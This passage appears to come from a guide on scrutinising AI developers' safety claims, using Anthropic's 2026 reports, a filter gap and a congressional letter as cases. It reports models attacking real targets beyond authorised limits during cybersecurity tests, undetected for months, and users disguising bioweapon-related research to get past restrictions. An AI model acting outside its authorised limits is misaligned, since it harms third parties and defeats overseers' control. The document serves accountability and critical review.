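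A company's later disclosures can also help, although they are not independent. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five biological cases in which users bypassed regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity. It described the people in the five cases as working scientists and could not tell whether they meant harm. The cases show that some people with relevant skills hide what they are doing, so a low risk rating should not assume that such attempts are rare.

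### Asking, and what members of Congress learned

Members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic on 10 August 2026 to ask about incidents in which its models had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. The letter was not about the filter gap, but the exchange is a useful example of how much a letter can obtain. Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026), the representative who had led the request, called the reply insufficient in a follow-up on 2 September. The table follows his account, which is a critic's account.

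| Subject | What Anthropic provided, according to Casar |
|---|---|
| How long the incidents went unnoticed | The earliest happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months |
| How the company found them | It began reviewing test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure |
| Logs of the incidents | Not released |
| How often in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised limits | No answer |
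| Whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July | No answer |
| Follow-up experiments | A description, with very little about the results |
| Whether safeguards on public products would have prevented the behaviour | Anthropic said they would have |

The dates were useful because they suggest that a competitor's disclosure, not Anthropic's monitoring, led to the discovery. The assurance about safeguards was much less useful. Casar pointed out that nobody outside the company could evaluate it without the logs, so under the procedure it counts as a claim that cannot be checked.

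He asked Anthropic for full answers by 15 September. His most useful questions were requests for a count, a date or a document, because readers can easily see whether Anthropic answered them. He also asked whether the company would commit to measures that guarantee no recurrence. No honest developer could promise that, so readers can learn little from Anthropic's silence.

A critic could ask similarly specific questions about the filter gap:

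- To Anthropic: what share of the exchanges did you still hold when you searched them, and did you link conversations by the same person?
- To Anthropic: what share of the known red-teaming attempts did Sonnet 5 flag?
- To a full-text reviewer: does the redacted material affect the rating for known weapons, and could Anthropic safely publish a summary?
- To the EU's AI Office: did the model reports that you hold mention the contractors' access?
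- To other developers: do your filters run on contractors' work, and when did someone last test them there?

The AI Office may be unable to answer in public. The question to other developers may be most useful, because Anthropic said it disclosed these failures partly so that others would look for the same gaps. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

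### The verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| February: the report's list covered the users exempt from the filters | Contradicted | Anthropic had left out about 50,000 contractors |
| February: the risk from known weapons is very low | Could not be checked in February; contradicted since August | Anthropic had redacted one threat variant, and later re-rated the February risk as low |
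| August: the filter gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk | Cannot be checked | The public cannot read the transcripts and does not know how many harmful ones the search missed |
| August: the models do not meet the threshold for new weapons | Cannot be checked | The answer depends on how Anthropic judges whether a model can stand in for an expert |

Anthropic changed the "very low" rating after learning that attackers could have had unfiltered access, not after finding an attack. A critic should therefore write that Anthropic's new rating contradicts the claim, without implying that anyone was harmed.

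The new rating of "low" is also unproven, because it rests on the same redacted material and on a transcript review that no outsider has publicly checked. A company is less likely to exaggerate when it admits a mistake, so the admission is fairly credible. But Anthropic's estimate of how much the mistake mattered still favours the company, so it deserves the same scrutiny as the original claim.

### Common errors

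Some redactions hide details that would help an attacker but leave the argument intact, as the one in the February list of security controls does. The easiest mistake for critics is to treat every redaction as concealment, which also rewards developers that publish summaries without marking what they left out.

A reviewer's agreement is also not proof. METR's reviews of the February and August reports covered automated research and misalignment, so its agreement is not evidence about weapons filters. A reviewer would not have found the filter gap by reading the redacted passages either, because Anthropic did not know about the gap when it wrote them. Anyone who cites a reviewer's agreement should give its date, the section it covers and the reviewer's reasons.

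Comparing ratings across changed thresholds can mislead in either direction. Anthropic rated the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, in both February and August. Between those dates its models became more capable and it reworded the threshold, so the matching ratings do not show that nothing changed. The rewording does not explain the corrected February rating, which concerns known weapons. The original and corrected February ratings are safer to compare because both describe the same danger at the same time, and Anthropic changed the rating only because it had learned about the gap.
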